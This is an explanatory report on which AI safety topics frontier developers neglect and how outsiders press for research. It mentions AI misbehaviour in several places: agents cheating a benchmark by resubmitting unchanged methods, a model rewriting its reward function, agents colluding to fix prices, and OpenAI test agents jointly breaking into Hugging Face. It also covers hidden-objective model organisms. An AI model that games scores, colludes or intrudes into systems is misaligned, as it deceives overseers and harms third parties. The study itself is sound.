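# Safety research that frontier AI companies neglect, and outside pressure to get it done

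## What neglected research is and how outsiders can change a research agenda

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also do much of the safety research on these models, testing them in-house before release and studying their effects on users afterward. Because the companies own the models and the usage records, their managers largely decide which safety questions anyone can study and which answers reach the public. Outside pressure is any attempt to change those decisions by people or institutions that don't control the research. Researchers, courts, regulators, funders, campaigners and some of the companies' own employees have tried it.

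Companies have far more resources for AI research than universities do. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Generative AI began in universities, but current breakthroughs increasingly depend on proprietary data and computing power that universities cannot get on comparable terms. The paper also points to commercial and competitive pressure to scale back activities that might slow the release of more powerful models.

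Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that funders and scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, although social movements or civil society groups say it is worth doing. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues first discussed the idea in *Science Studies and Activism* (2002). They suggested that a field's whole research portfolio might be lopsided because of cultural blinders, because the people affected have no part in science policy, or because momentum has locked the field into one path. They also conceded that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research, so nobody can prove conclusively that the balance is wrong. This weakens every later complaint of neglect, because such complaints always depend partly on a judgment about what matters.

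### Not done, withheld, not acted on

"Neglect" covers three situations. In the simplest, nobody does the research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and did not expect the companies' incentive to work on it to grow much.

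Companies can also do research and withhold the results. Suppose a developer found that months of daily conversation with its chatbot left some users lonelier, and didn't publish the finding. Real examples are hard to find because a withheld study leaves no public trace until somebody leaks it, a court orders its release or the company changes its mind. Historians of medicine have had more time to find such cases. In *Symposium*, a commentary on ignorance in reproductive medicine, Bell (2021) recalls her earlier study of DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage that went on sale in the United States in 1941. Scientists, physicians, regulators and manufacturers had suppressed or set aside warnings of its dangers to women.

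Research can also be neglected after someone has done it, and perhaps published it, if the findings change nothing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a report on abuse operations that AI systems partly ran by themselves. The report predicted more of these operations as AI agents improved. According to the paper, these documented risks did not lead to proportionate investment in research on safeguards for models already in use. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "proportionate", for which there is no agreed measure.

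The distinction matters because each kind of neglect needs a different remedy. A grant can fund a study that nobody has run, and a court order can make a company disclose results it has withheld. Neither makes a company act on a worrying result it has already published. Outsiders also often cannot tell which situation they face, since a company that never studied a question and one that withheld an unwelcome answer both publish nothing.

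### Why research follows money, and where it does not

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest early account of undone science and compares four field studies. It starts from the argument of David Hess, a sociologist and one of its six authors, that elites set the priorities of both public and private funders. Hess adds that research has become so complex and expensive that few people can do it without those funders. As a result, he argues, the knowledge produced tends to reflect the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups.

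They add, however, that "it is only a tendency", and their reasons for the exceptions are the useful part for anyone who wants to change a research agenda. Funders vary, and both elites and social movements disagree among themselves. Scientists also keep some autonomy and can finish some projects without outside money. But even when somebody completes the missing research, other scientists may stigmatise the findings and think less of the people who produced them.

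Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, adds that, aside from money, research may go undone because powerful actors do not support it, or because it offers scientists little reputation and few career openings. The last reason applies in universities as much as in companies.

The four field studies rely mainly on interviews and time spent with the groups concerned. Three deal with health and the environment, and Frickel and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold in other fields. The studies are best read as descriptions of mechanisms that may or may not occur in AI.

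### Residents who took their own air samples

Gwen Ottinger's study gives the most exact account of how outsiders get research done and where they get stuck. Between 2001 and 2003, she was a technical volunteer for two environmental groups, one in Oakland, California, and one in New Orleans.

People who live next to refineries and chemical plants suspected that the emissions made them ill, but there was little research they would trust to confirm or refute this. They took air samples themselves instead of petitioning a regulator or a university for a new research programme. They used a cheap device called the bucket, which a Californian engineering firm had designed in 1994 and the Oakland group had adapted for wider use. A bucket collects air over a few minutes, so residents can take a sample when the air is at its worst, while a plant is flaring (burning off gas) or just after an accident.

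To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators filled steel canisters over twenty-four hours, every sixth day, and Louisiana set its limits for individual chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year. But residents and regulators analysed their samples by the same federal laboratory method, which gave the residents credibility because experts could compare bucket and canister results directly. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory had also tested the bucket early on, so activists could call it "EPA-approved" and answer the charge that the device itself had produced the chemicals. In Norco, Louisiana, residents' buckets showed very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and in 2002 Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme there.

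The official standards then worked against the residents. In 2001 the New Orleans group, the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, announced that a sample from near a refinery in New Sarpy held benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Experts rejected claims of this kind outright. An official at the state's environmental department told Ottinger that one cannot apply such data to an air standard, because the standard is an average. He was right about the arithmetic. If the limit is an eight-hour average, five minutes at 29 times the limit and clean air for the rest of the period average out to less than a third of it.

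The residents wanted to know whether short peaks do damage that an average hides, and the arithmetic does not answer that. Nobody had settled the question, but regulators had in effect answered it in advance by writing the limits as averages. Officials could therefore treat the residents' evidence as irrelevant without arguing the point. When buckets did lead to more monitoring, it was mostly to confirm the residents' readings, trace the source and repair what everyone assumed was an isolated fault. Even Shell's programme in Norco concentrated on long-term averages, so it could reveal little about the peaks.

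The method depends on residents having access to the air on their side of the fence. An outsider can similarly ask a public chatbot questions, but cannot sample its training data or other people's conversations with it. The developer can also always reply, as the state official did, that the outsider has measured the wrong thing.

### Undoable science

Some missing research is impossible to finish. Jeff Howard interviewed 27 people about a 1990s dispute over chlorine chemistry around the Great Lakes. Government and industry agreed to use public science to identify harmful chlorinated chemicals one at a time, and to have the state restrict those proven harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, wanted to presume the whole class was dangerous and phase out most of its uses.

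Their argument was about feasibility as much as about poison. Tens of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products exist, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Testing them all in their various mixtures is beyond any budget and beyond the available methods. Frickel and colleagues call this undoable science: research that people demand but that cannot in practice settle the question. A call for more of it can backfire, since each new request for a study of one more chemical lends support to a procedure that will never catch up. (Critics of AI companies disagree over a related point, whether more research is the right thing to ask for.)

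Whether a study is feasible depends partly on who has to prove what. Under the phase-out proposal, industry would have had to show that particular chlorinated chemicals were both essential and safe. The list of chemicals to study would presumably have been short, and the companies had the money to work through it. Shifting the burden of proof would therefore have made an impossible research programme manageable.

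The proposal was never adopted. Industry resisted it bitterly, the two governments would not act, and its backers stopped promoting it in the mid-1990s. The slower approach had some success. A 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants required countries to phase out twelve chlorinated substances, each because of its own well-documented record. Thousands of others remained unregulated when Frickel and colleagues wrote.

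### Knowledge that some people would rather not have

Frickel and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Matthias Gross between known unknowns that people think are worth pursuing and negative knowledge, which people judge dangerous or not worth pursuing. A movement that demands undone science considers it worth pursuing, but a funder or a research community may consider the same question negative knowledge.

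The same split can occur within a movement. Sahra Gibbon studied a prominent British breast cancer charity through more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Breast cancer has a large and successful patient movement, but most of the women she met raised money for genetic research and thought it improper to tell scientists what to study. Only a marginal part of the movement saw environmental causes as undone science. An AI developer's critics may likewise want quite different research from one another, or trust the experts' own priorities.

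Outsiders can also stop research. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 scientists at prestigious American universities about work they would not do. Formal bans explained some of these decisions, but more often the scientists had been warned off by stories of colleagues who came under attack. One researcher avoided primates because he feared animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers held back from trials that teach alcoholics to drink moderately, because Alcoholics Anonymous had made lifelong abstinence the accepted goal. Kempner chose her interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so the study can't show how common they are. But it does suggest a risk in using public attacks to change research. A company that meets outrage each time it publishes an unwelcome result may decide to publish fewer, and Kempner's scientists made that sort of decision in private.

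### Mobilised publics and undone computer science

In *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess later widened his account to "mobilised publics", a term that covers social movements, advocacy organisations, professionals such as doctors and engineers, entrepreneurs, inventors and religious reformers. He sees a historical trend of industry gaining influence over science, and a kind of second trend of scientists and regulators becoming more responsive to patients, users and other people with little power. The second trend runs against the first, he says, but does not necessarily balance it.

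The wider set of actors matters because some of them have resources. Hess's 2016 book *Undone Science* describes three ways a coalition can get round a resistant industry: it can find allies in a neighbouring industry, argue for change in terms of the industry's own ideology, or redefine a policy so that it serves a second purpose and attracts new supporters. *Science as Social Struggle*, Raza's review of the book, highlights Iceland Foods, which responded to public unease about genetically modified food by marketing alternatives. Competition between firms helped the campaigners in that case. It is much less certain that competition can help among a handful of frontier AI developers, since customers who want the most capable models have few suppliers to choose from. Raza also objects that Hess treats capitalism as a background condition, and argues that it is the main constraint on which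 research gets done.

The concept of undone science came out of fights over pollution and needs some adjustment to fit software. *What is 'undone computer science'?* (Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo, 2026) introduces a special issue of *Philosophia Scientiæ* that attempts this, after conferences in Nantes in 2024 and Esch-sur-Alzette in 2026. Two of the changes are useful here. First, the concept includes research that was withheld as well as research that nobody did, since the organisers' call for papers covered the "systematic non-production and non-dissemination of knowledge". Second, computer scientists can identify the gaps in their own field without a protest movement.

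They also cite Sara Hooker's argument that hardware determines which ideas succeed. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, and the chips happened to suit deep learning but not methods that needed different machines. This resembles the chlorine case, in which Howard's sources held that a century of investment had left other kinds of chemistry undeveloped. However, none of the special issue's four research articles deals with the safety of frontier models. They cover small-scale machine learning, software for a shrinking economy, the notion of scale, and the human side of programming.

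### Means of pressure and a scale of results

Outsiders have six main means of pressure.

- They can name a gap, as Delaney and Guest did. This costs little and obliges nobody to respond.
- They can do the study outside, like the residents with their buckets.
- They can pay for it. Wehling describes associations of patients with rare diseases that fund small projects, offer research awards and support doctoral students, and so draw scientists to conditions that mainstream medicine had long passed over.
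- They can compel research or disclosure by law or lawsuit. In France, families and their clinical allies went to court over DES and, as Bell reports, won social recognition of the harm it had done.
- They can gain access to a developer's systems, records or staff, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for a period.
- They can damage a company's reputation, with the risk that Kempner's interviews bring out.

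In practice people combine these approaches. According to Wehling, environmental and consumer groups that worried about nanotechnology called for research on its risks, sometimes initiated or conducted it themselves, and helped put the subject on the official agenda with quite limited resources.

An item on an agenda is a modest result, and campaigners and companies both have reasons to describe modest results as large ones. The cases therefore need a common measure. The following scale is this report's own and does not come from the literature on undone science:

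1. The developer, or an authority over it, acknowledges the gap in public.
2. The developer discloses information that it already had.
3. Somebody runs a new study of the neglected question.
4. Independent evidence exists, from people whose work the developer does not control.
5. The developer changes a product or a training practice.

The steps can come in a different order, and a later one can happen without the earlier ones. For example, a company can change a product without admitting that a question was open. When a change follows outside pressure, the timing alone does not show that the pressure caused it, since the company may have planned the change anyway.

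Norco shows that a real case can be hard to score cleanly. The residents had independent evidence before Shell began its monitoring programme. When Shell presented the programme, one of its engineers accepted the residents' data as legitimate, which amounts to an acknowledgement. The monitoring was also a new study, but it measured averages, and the residents had asked about peaks.

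## Two counts of what the companies publish

Most claims that AI companies neglect a safety topic rest on a count of papers, and two such counts deal directly with the frontier developers. Delaney, Guest and their colleague Zoe Williams counted papers about building safe systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, also covered research on products already in use and compared the companies with universities. The first count's data end in July 2024 and the second's in March 2025, so their findings need checking against later work.

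### Eighty papers in eleven categories

Delaney and Guest defined safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They excluded some useful work, such as reducing the risks of systems already released. They drew up a list of eleven approaches from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They went through the three companies' websites by hand, and searched the main preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to the single approach that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. An early version of the count missed some papers because of a coding error, which they corrected in September 2024.

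| Approach | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgments, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
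| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Building systems whose safe behaviour follows from their construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately making models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
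| Multi-agent safety | Studying risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it acts against its developer's wishes | 0 | 0% |

Each of the 80 papers is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the 1% for model organisms is a single paper. Delaney and Guest mention an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and describe it as an overlap between power-seeking and model organisms. Moving one such paper into model organisms would double that category's total.

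The zero for multi-agent safety is also unreliable. Google DeepMind had already published relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among several AI agents. The search missed such papers if the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to them, or the title, like "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the keywords. Three more papers would have raised the category from zero to 3.6%, about the same as honest AI. The order of the bottom seven rows therefore means little, but the gap between those rows and the top four is much too wide for a few missed papers to explain.

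### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Companies may do research they never publish, so Delaney and Guest also asked what a company could gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives: a reputation for safety, which attracts staff and customers; help in complying with regulation; and more useful products.

Human feedback does well on all three. In the main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The resulting chatbot offends fewer users, which protects the company's reputation, and is less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which reduces legal risk. The largest gain is in usefulness, because a model trained this way responds to a request instead of merely predicting the next words of a text.

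Companies have less incentive to do more speculative work in the same category. One example is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Debate may one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it was too undeveloped to improve any product on sale, and Delaney and Guest expected companies to prefer techniques that would be useful sooner.

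Safety by design does badly on all three. The category covers formal proofs that a system stays below a given level of risk, mathematical work on what an agent is ("agent foundations") and AI modelled closely on the human brain. These are long-term bets that attract little public attention. A regulator cannot realistically order a company to make a foundational discovery, although it might require safe-by-design systems once someone has shown how to build them. The research is also unlikely to improve current products, and demonstrably safe systems may be simpler and less capable than their rivals, at least at first.

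Interpretability fits this scheme less well. Few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it is the second-largest category. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 papers mentioned in Delaney and Guest's text (their corrected table has 19). Delaney and Guest suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than incentives common to all developers. They had left values out of the analysis because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of research topics. This simplification was reasonable, but it made the forecasts less reliable wherever one company has strong convictions.

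### The forecast about neglected topics

Delaney and Guest predicted that the incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay weak. They gave specific reasons for model organisms. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model may alarm people, and the results may give governments evidence for new rules. The results may also hurt the company in court, since a firm is easier to find negligent if it can be shown to have known how its products could fail. And because model organisms are simpler than the best models, a company learns little from them about making the best models more useful.

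Anthropic and OpenAI have both published research of this kind since then. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic released *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad answers in narrow subjects, which made the models misbehave much more widely, and then reversed the effect by training them on a few hundred harmless examples.

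The forecast therefore looks poor as a prediction of output. Delaney and Guest partly allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue "even if it seems to be against the incentives". OpenAI's work is harder to explain on their account. Perhaps they overestimated the legal risk, because a flaw that researchers plant in an experimental model is weak evidence that the company knew of a flaw in its product. Safety research as a whole has also grown quickly, so a few prominent papers don't show that the topic's share of it has grown.

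The other two predictions have proved more accurate. On multi-agent safety, Strauss and colleagues still found research on AI agents "notably absent" from the companies' safety papers up to March 2025, despite rapid growth in products that use agents.

For safety by design, there are figures for the whole field but not for each company. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, mostly because the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold. Safety papers were 0.5% of 6,946 papers in 2020 and 6.4% of 20,160 in 2025, or roughly 35 and 1,290. So there were about six papers on agent foundations in the first year and seven or eight in the last. Formal guarantees have meanwhile drawn public money, notably in Britain, which reduces the need for companies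 to pay for them.

### Papers about products in use

Strauss and his colleagues asked instead how much research studies AI systems after their release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

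The paper's main table has a row for "All Generative AI" with 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers, or 8,261 in total. This row must exclude safety, because the counts reach 9,439 only when the 1,178 safety papers are added. Adding each group's safety papers to its count gives 2,540 company papers, of which 383 (15%) are on safety, and 6,899 university papers, of which 795 (12%) are. On this definition, safety made up a larger share of the companies' published work than of the universities'.

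Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Suppose five people write a paper that earns 100 citations. Three work at Google DeepMind, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample. Google DeepMind gets 0.6 of a paper and 60 citations, Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper and 20 citations, and the remaining fifth is not counted. This fractional authorship reduces the companies' total from 2,540 papers to 1,527 and the universities' from 6,899 to 3,578.

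Only 67 of those 1,527 company papers dealt with what the study treats as high-stakes areas of deployment: medicine, finance, commercial uses, misinformation, behavioural effects such as persuasion, accuracy, copyright, and disclosure. That is 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The universities produced 217 such papers, or 6% of their total.

Strauss and his colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so the categories are rough. Any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract counts as a finance paper, and only 18% of the finance papers were also safety papers. "Reward-hacking", where a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it, counts as a behavioural topic even if the experiment took place only in a laboratory. The word lists can also miss relevant papers. A study of an AI system that advises patients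 would count as medical only if its title or abstract used one of a few terms such as "hospital" or "clinician".

Accuracy, which mostly means hallucinations and coding errors, accounts for 24 of the companies' 67 papers and 28 of the universities' 217. Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much on it as the universities did. Without accuracy, the remaining papers make up about 3% of the companies' total output and about 5% of the universities'. The companies' greater focus on accuracy is what we would expect from Delaney and Guest's third incentive, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8. The universities published 16 on behavioural effects and the companies published 6, and none of those papers covered addiction or users who form relationships with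 a chatbot.

### Why the universities' figure is also low

Commercial motives can't be the only thing holding this research back. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share is only slightly higher, at 6% compared with the companies' 4%.

Part of the answer is that academics have limited access to data and have to work with press reports and a few collections of released chats. Another part is that the count begins almost three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in those years there were few widely used products to study.

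Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for research on addiction and deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to AI). They suggest five reasons why it is scarce. Two concern companies, which must comply with existing law and have a commercial interest in products that people trust and find comfortable. Another two apply equally to universities. Some harms are harder to identify than others, and a slow loss of skill is harder to see than a violent image. Researchers also need publications, which favours problems with ready-made datasets and quick results. The fifth reason is that industry has captured the academic agenda, so universities follow behind, examining or improving what companies make. They acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

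*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) collects some evidence for the idea of capture. At two leading machine-learning conferences, the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% in 2008/09 to 47% in 2018/19. Among new PhDs in AI-related fields in the United States and Canada, the share who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Companies also sponsor the main conferences, and their employees hold many of the organising posts.

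On the other hand, Strauss and his colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied. If the companies influence academics, it would have to be mainly through jobs, funding and which problems are fashionable. In that case, the 6% wouldn't measure how much deployment research academics would do without that influence. It also doesn't show that they would do much more, since the data would still be missing and the studies would still be difficult.

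### How much depends on the definition

Two more recent counts cover many of the same conferences but differ on how much safety research there is. For 2025, Silva puts it at 6.4% of papers, while Chalkidis and Søgaard put it at about 12% of roughly 18,000 papers. The counts include somewhat different conferences, but their definitions of safety probably explain more of the gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords and defined safety broadly, including discrimination and false information. Silva gave a language model a narrow description of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and put harms to people and groups under "AI ethics".

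The choice affects the conclusions. By Silva's count, direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers and 11% of the safety papers. But each paper could have only one label, and the definition of ethics already named such harms, so the method itself produced part of the gap. This problem does not affect Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Those metrics suit questions that researchers can answer by running a model, but researchers can't use them to find out how a year of using one affects a person.

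The definitions hardly matter for that kind of harm, because the numbers are so small. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on threats to cognition and mental health among the 18,000. They found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

### Research that never becomes a paper

Delaney and Guest acknowledge that their count leaves out unpublished work. A company may keep quiet about a safety technique because it also makes models more capable and competitors would copy it, or it may simply not bother to write the paper. Companies may be doing far more robustness research than the ten papers suggest, since publishing a defence can help people get round it. Published output on generative AI also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Stricter publication rules may be one reason, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies did less research.

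Both counts also omit system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Delaney and Guest counted only papers, and Strauss and his colleagues explicitly excluded the cards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert assessment, however, cites the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as evidence, and marks them with an asterisk as industry-affiliated. A developer that moves its safety results from papers to system cards will seem to be doing less research, even if it publishes just as many results.

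Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for the missing topics in the system cards and technical reports for seven series of American and Chinese models from 2022 to 2025. Their test was lenient, counting a topic if the developer discussed it, tested for it or merely stated an intention to reduce the risk. Developers covered discrimination from the beginning and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years of the period, but deskilling and addiction remained marginal. For these two topics at least, leaving out the system cards did not create the gap.

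No count measures quality. Fractional authorship gives a landmark experiment the same credit as a minor benchmark if their authors come from the same institutions. Citations partly make up for this. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' 22, so the companies' choice of topics probably matters more than their number of papers implies. But the citation data are incomplete. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations and seems to be missing from Strauss's dataset, where OpenAI's total is only 17,709.

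A count also cannot show how much research a topic needs, which may range from one good experiment for a narrow question to well over a hundred papers for a hard one. Delaney and Guest deliberately leave this open, and they warn funders not to choose projects from their table alone because it doesn't cover how promising each approach is or whether the research could do harm.

Finally, publishing research doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, 2024) summarises a study of this problem by Ahmed and three co-authors, with data from 2010 to 2022. They looked for responsible-AI research, meaning work on ethics and social effects, at every firm with at least one American AI patent. Of the 1,771 such firms, 3.3% engaged in it meaningfully, as did 11.2% of the 519 that published any AI research. Both percentages come to about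 58 firms, so they probably describe the same group.

Ahmed and his co-authors then checked which industry papers AI patents cited, and found more than 1,400 on conventional AI and three on responsible AI. This is some evidence that companies do not act on responsible AI research even when their own staff write it, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Most of the 1,771 firms are very different from OpenAI, and a company that changes its model after a study of bias has little reason to patent the change.

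### Whether AI labour makes neglected topics affordable

Some topics may go unstudied because there are too few researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research now has many more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI systems could do much of the work, a company would no longer have to drop one topic to study another.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who worked at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme, tested how well AI agents could mitigate ten known failings of language models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The failings included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training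 method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single graphics chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 60 out of 100 on a benchmark and reaches 90, the method has achieved 75% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that achieves 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

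The agents improved the models on all ten failings. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

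For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failings the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got only one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This comparison excludes the graphics chips and, more importantly, the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

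Neglected topics usually lack benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose failings that were already widely studied, and they say that without benchmarks the agents have nothing to optimise. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. So anyone who wanted to use this method on an unstudied harm would first have to build several reliable tests for it, and that would be most of the expensive human work.

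Some topics with few papers in Delaney and Guest's count already have public benchmarks that agents could work on. Honesty and power-seeking had three papers each in 2024, and both had such benchmarks by 2026. Other topics are much further from that stage. Researchers cannot find out in half an hour on a graphics chip whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier or less skilled. Studying failures that appear only after agents have worked for days would require long and costly runs, as Chen and colleagues point out. Cheaper labour also does not address the legal and reputational worries that Delaney and Guest listed for model organisms.

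The agents also tended to follow the existing literature. Of their proposals on sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, and 95% of those on power-seeking used one family of methods. This may be efficient, but it seems unlikely to find ideas that a field has overlooked. When Chen and colleagues rejected familiar proposals, the agents produced more unusual ones. The winning method then did much better in a behavioural audit for power-seeking and worse in one for sycophancy.

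The results of more theoretical work, such as safety by design, are difficult to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a programme of automated research could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Much of alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to judge, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, and a developer would wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that agents under pressure to score well will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The researchers could catch it because they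 had fixed tests and a record of the agents' reasoning, neither of which would come with a new theory of agency.

Outsiders may gain more from this than the companies do. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and the models they trained in the main experiment are small and openly available. A university group with its own benchmarks for a neglected harm could run the same procedure without asking a developer for access to its research. But to match the published results, the group would probably still have to pay a developer to use its model, because the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

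## Research on interacting agents before and after the Hugging Face attack

Delaney and Guest found no papers on multi-agent safety in their 2024 count. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) Researchers had asked for work on this kind of risk well before the accident, so the effects of their requests can be compared with those of the accident itself.

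### What a test of one model leaves out

Developers often test a model by giving a single copy of it a task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a failure that such a test would miss. Groups of four agents, all running on the same model, had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and Anthropic split the facts that favoured the better one among them. The agents then talked and voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, but groups running on most of the models did so in only 17% to 36% of 400 rounds, which is worse than chance. The exception was Mythos 5, whose groups chose correctly about 85% of the time.

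Some failures happen only when there is more than one agent. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, each aiming for the highest profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list. In another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity all settled on trying about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing the same would probably have got its job done.

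Groups of agents may also be more capable than tests of a single agent suggest. Anthropic let 45 agents running on its Mythos Preview model search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share what they learned on a forum. They found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because roughly half of its finds were in code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods seem about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so testers who relied on separate agents would have missed most of what the group found.

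All of these agents ran on Anthropic's models. Anthropic expects agents with different developers and histories to behave less alike, so its results are a poor guide to how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

### Requests for the missing research

In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues made the fullest early request for research on interacting agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report with more than 40 authors. They sorted the risks into three groups: agents with the same aim fail to coordinate, agents with different aims come into conflict, or agents cooperate in ways that people do not want (collusion). They asked for tests of how models behave together, because developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon have to deal with one another. One author, Jakob Foerster, was also affiliated with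 Meta, so at least some people in the industry knew about the gap.

Meanwhile, the companies were building groups of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which one agent plans a search and creates others to carry out parts of it in parallel. Its lessons are about system architecture, tool design and the wording of instructions. By 2026 OpenAI was also training models to delegate work to other agents. Delaney and Guest's account of incentives would predict this, because a company can sell a team of agents that finishes a task.

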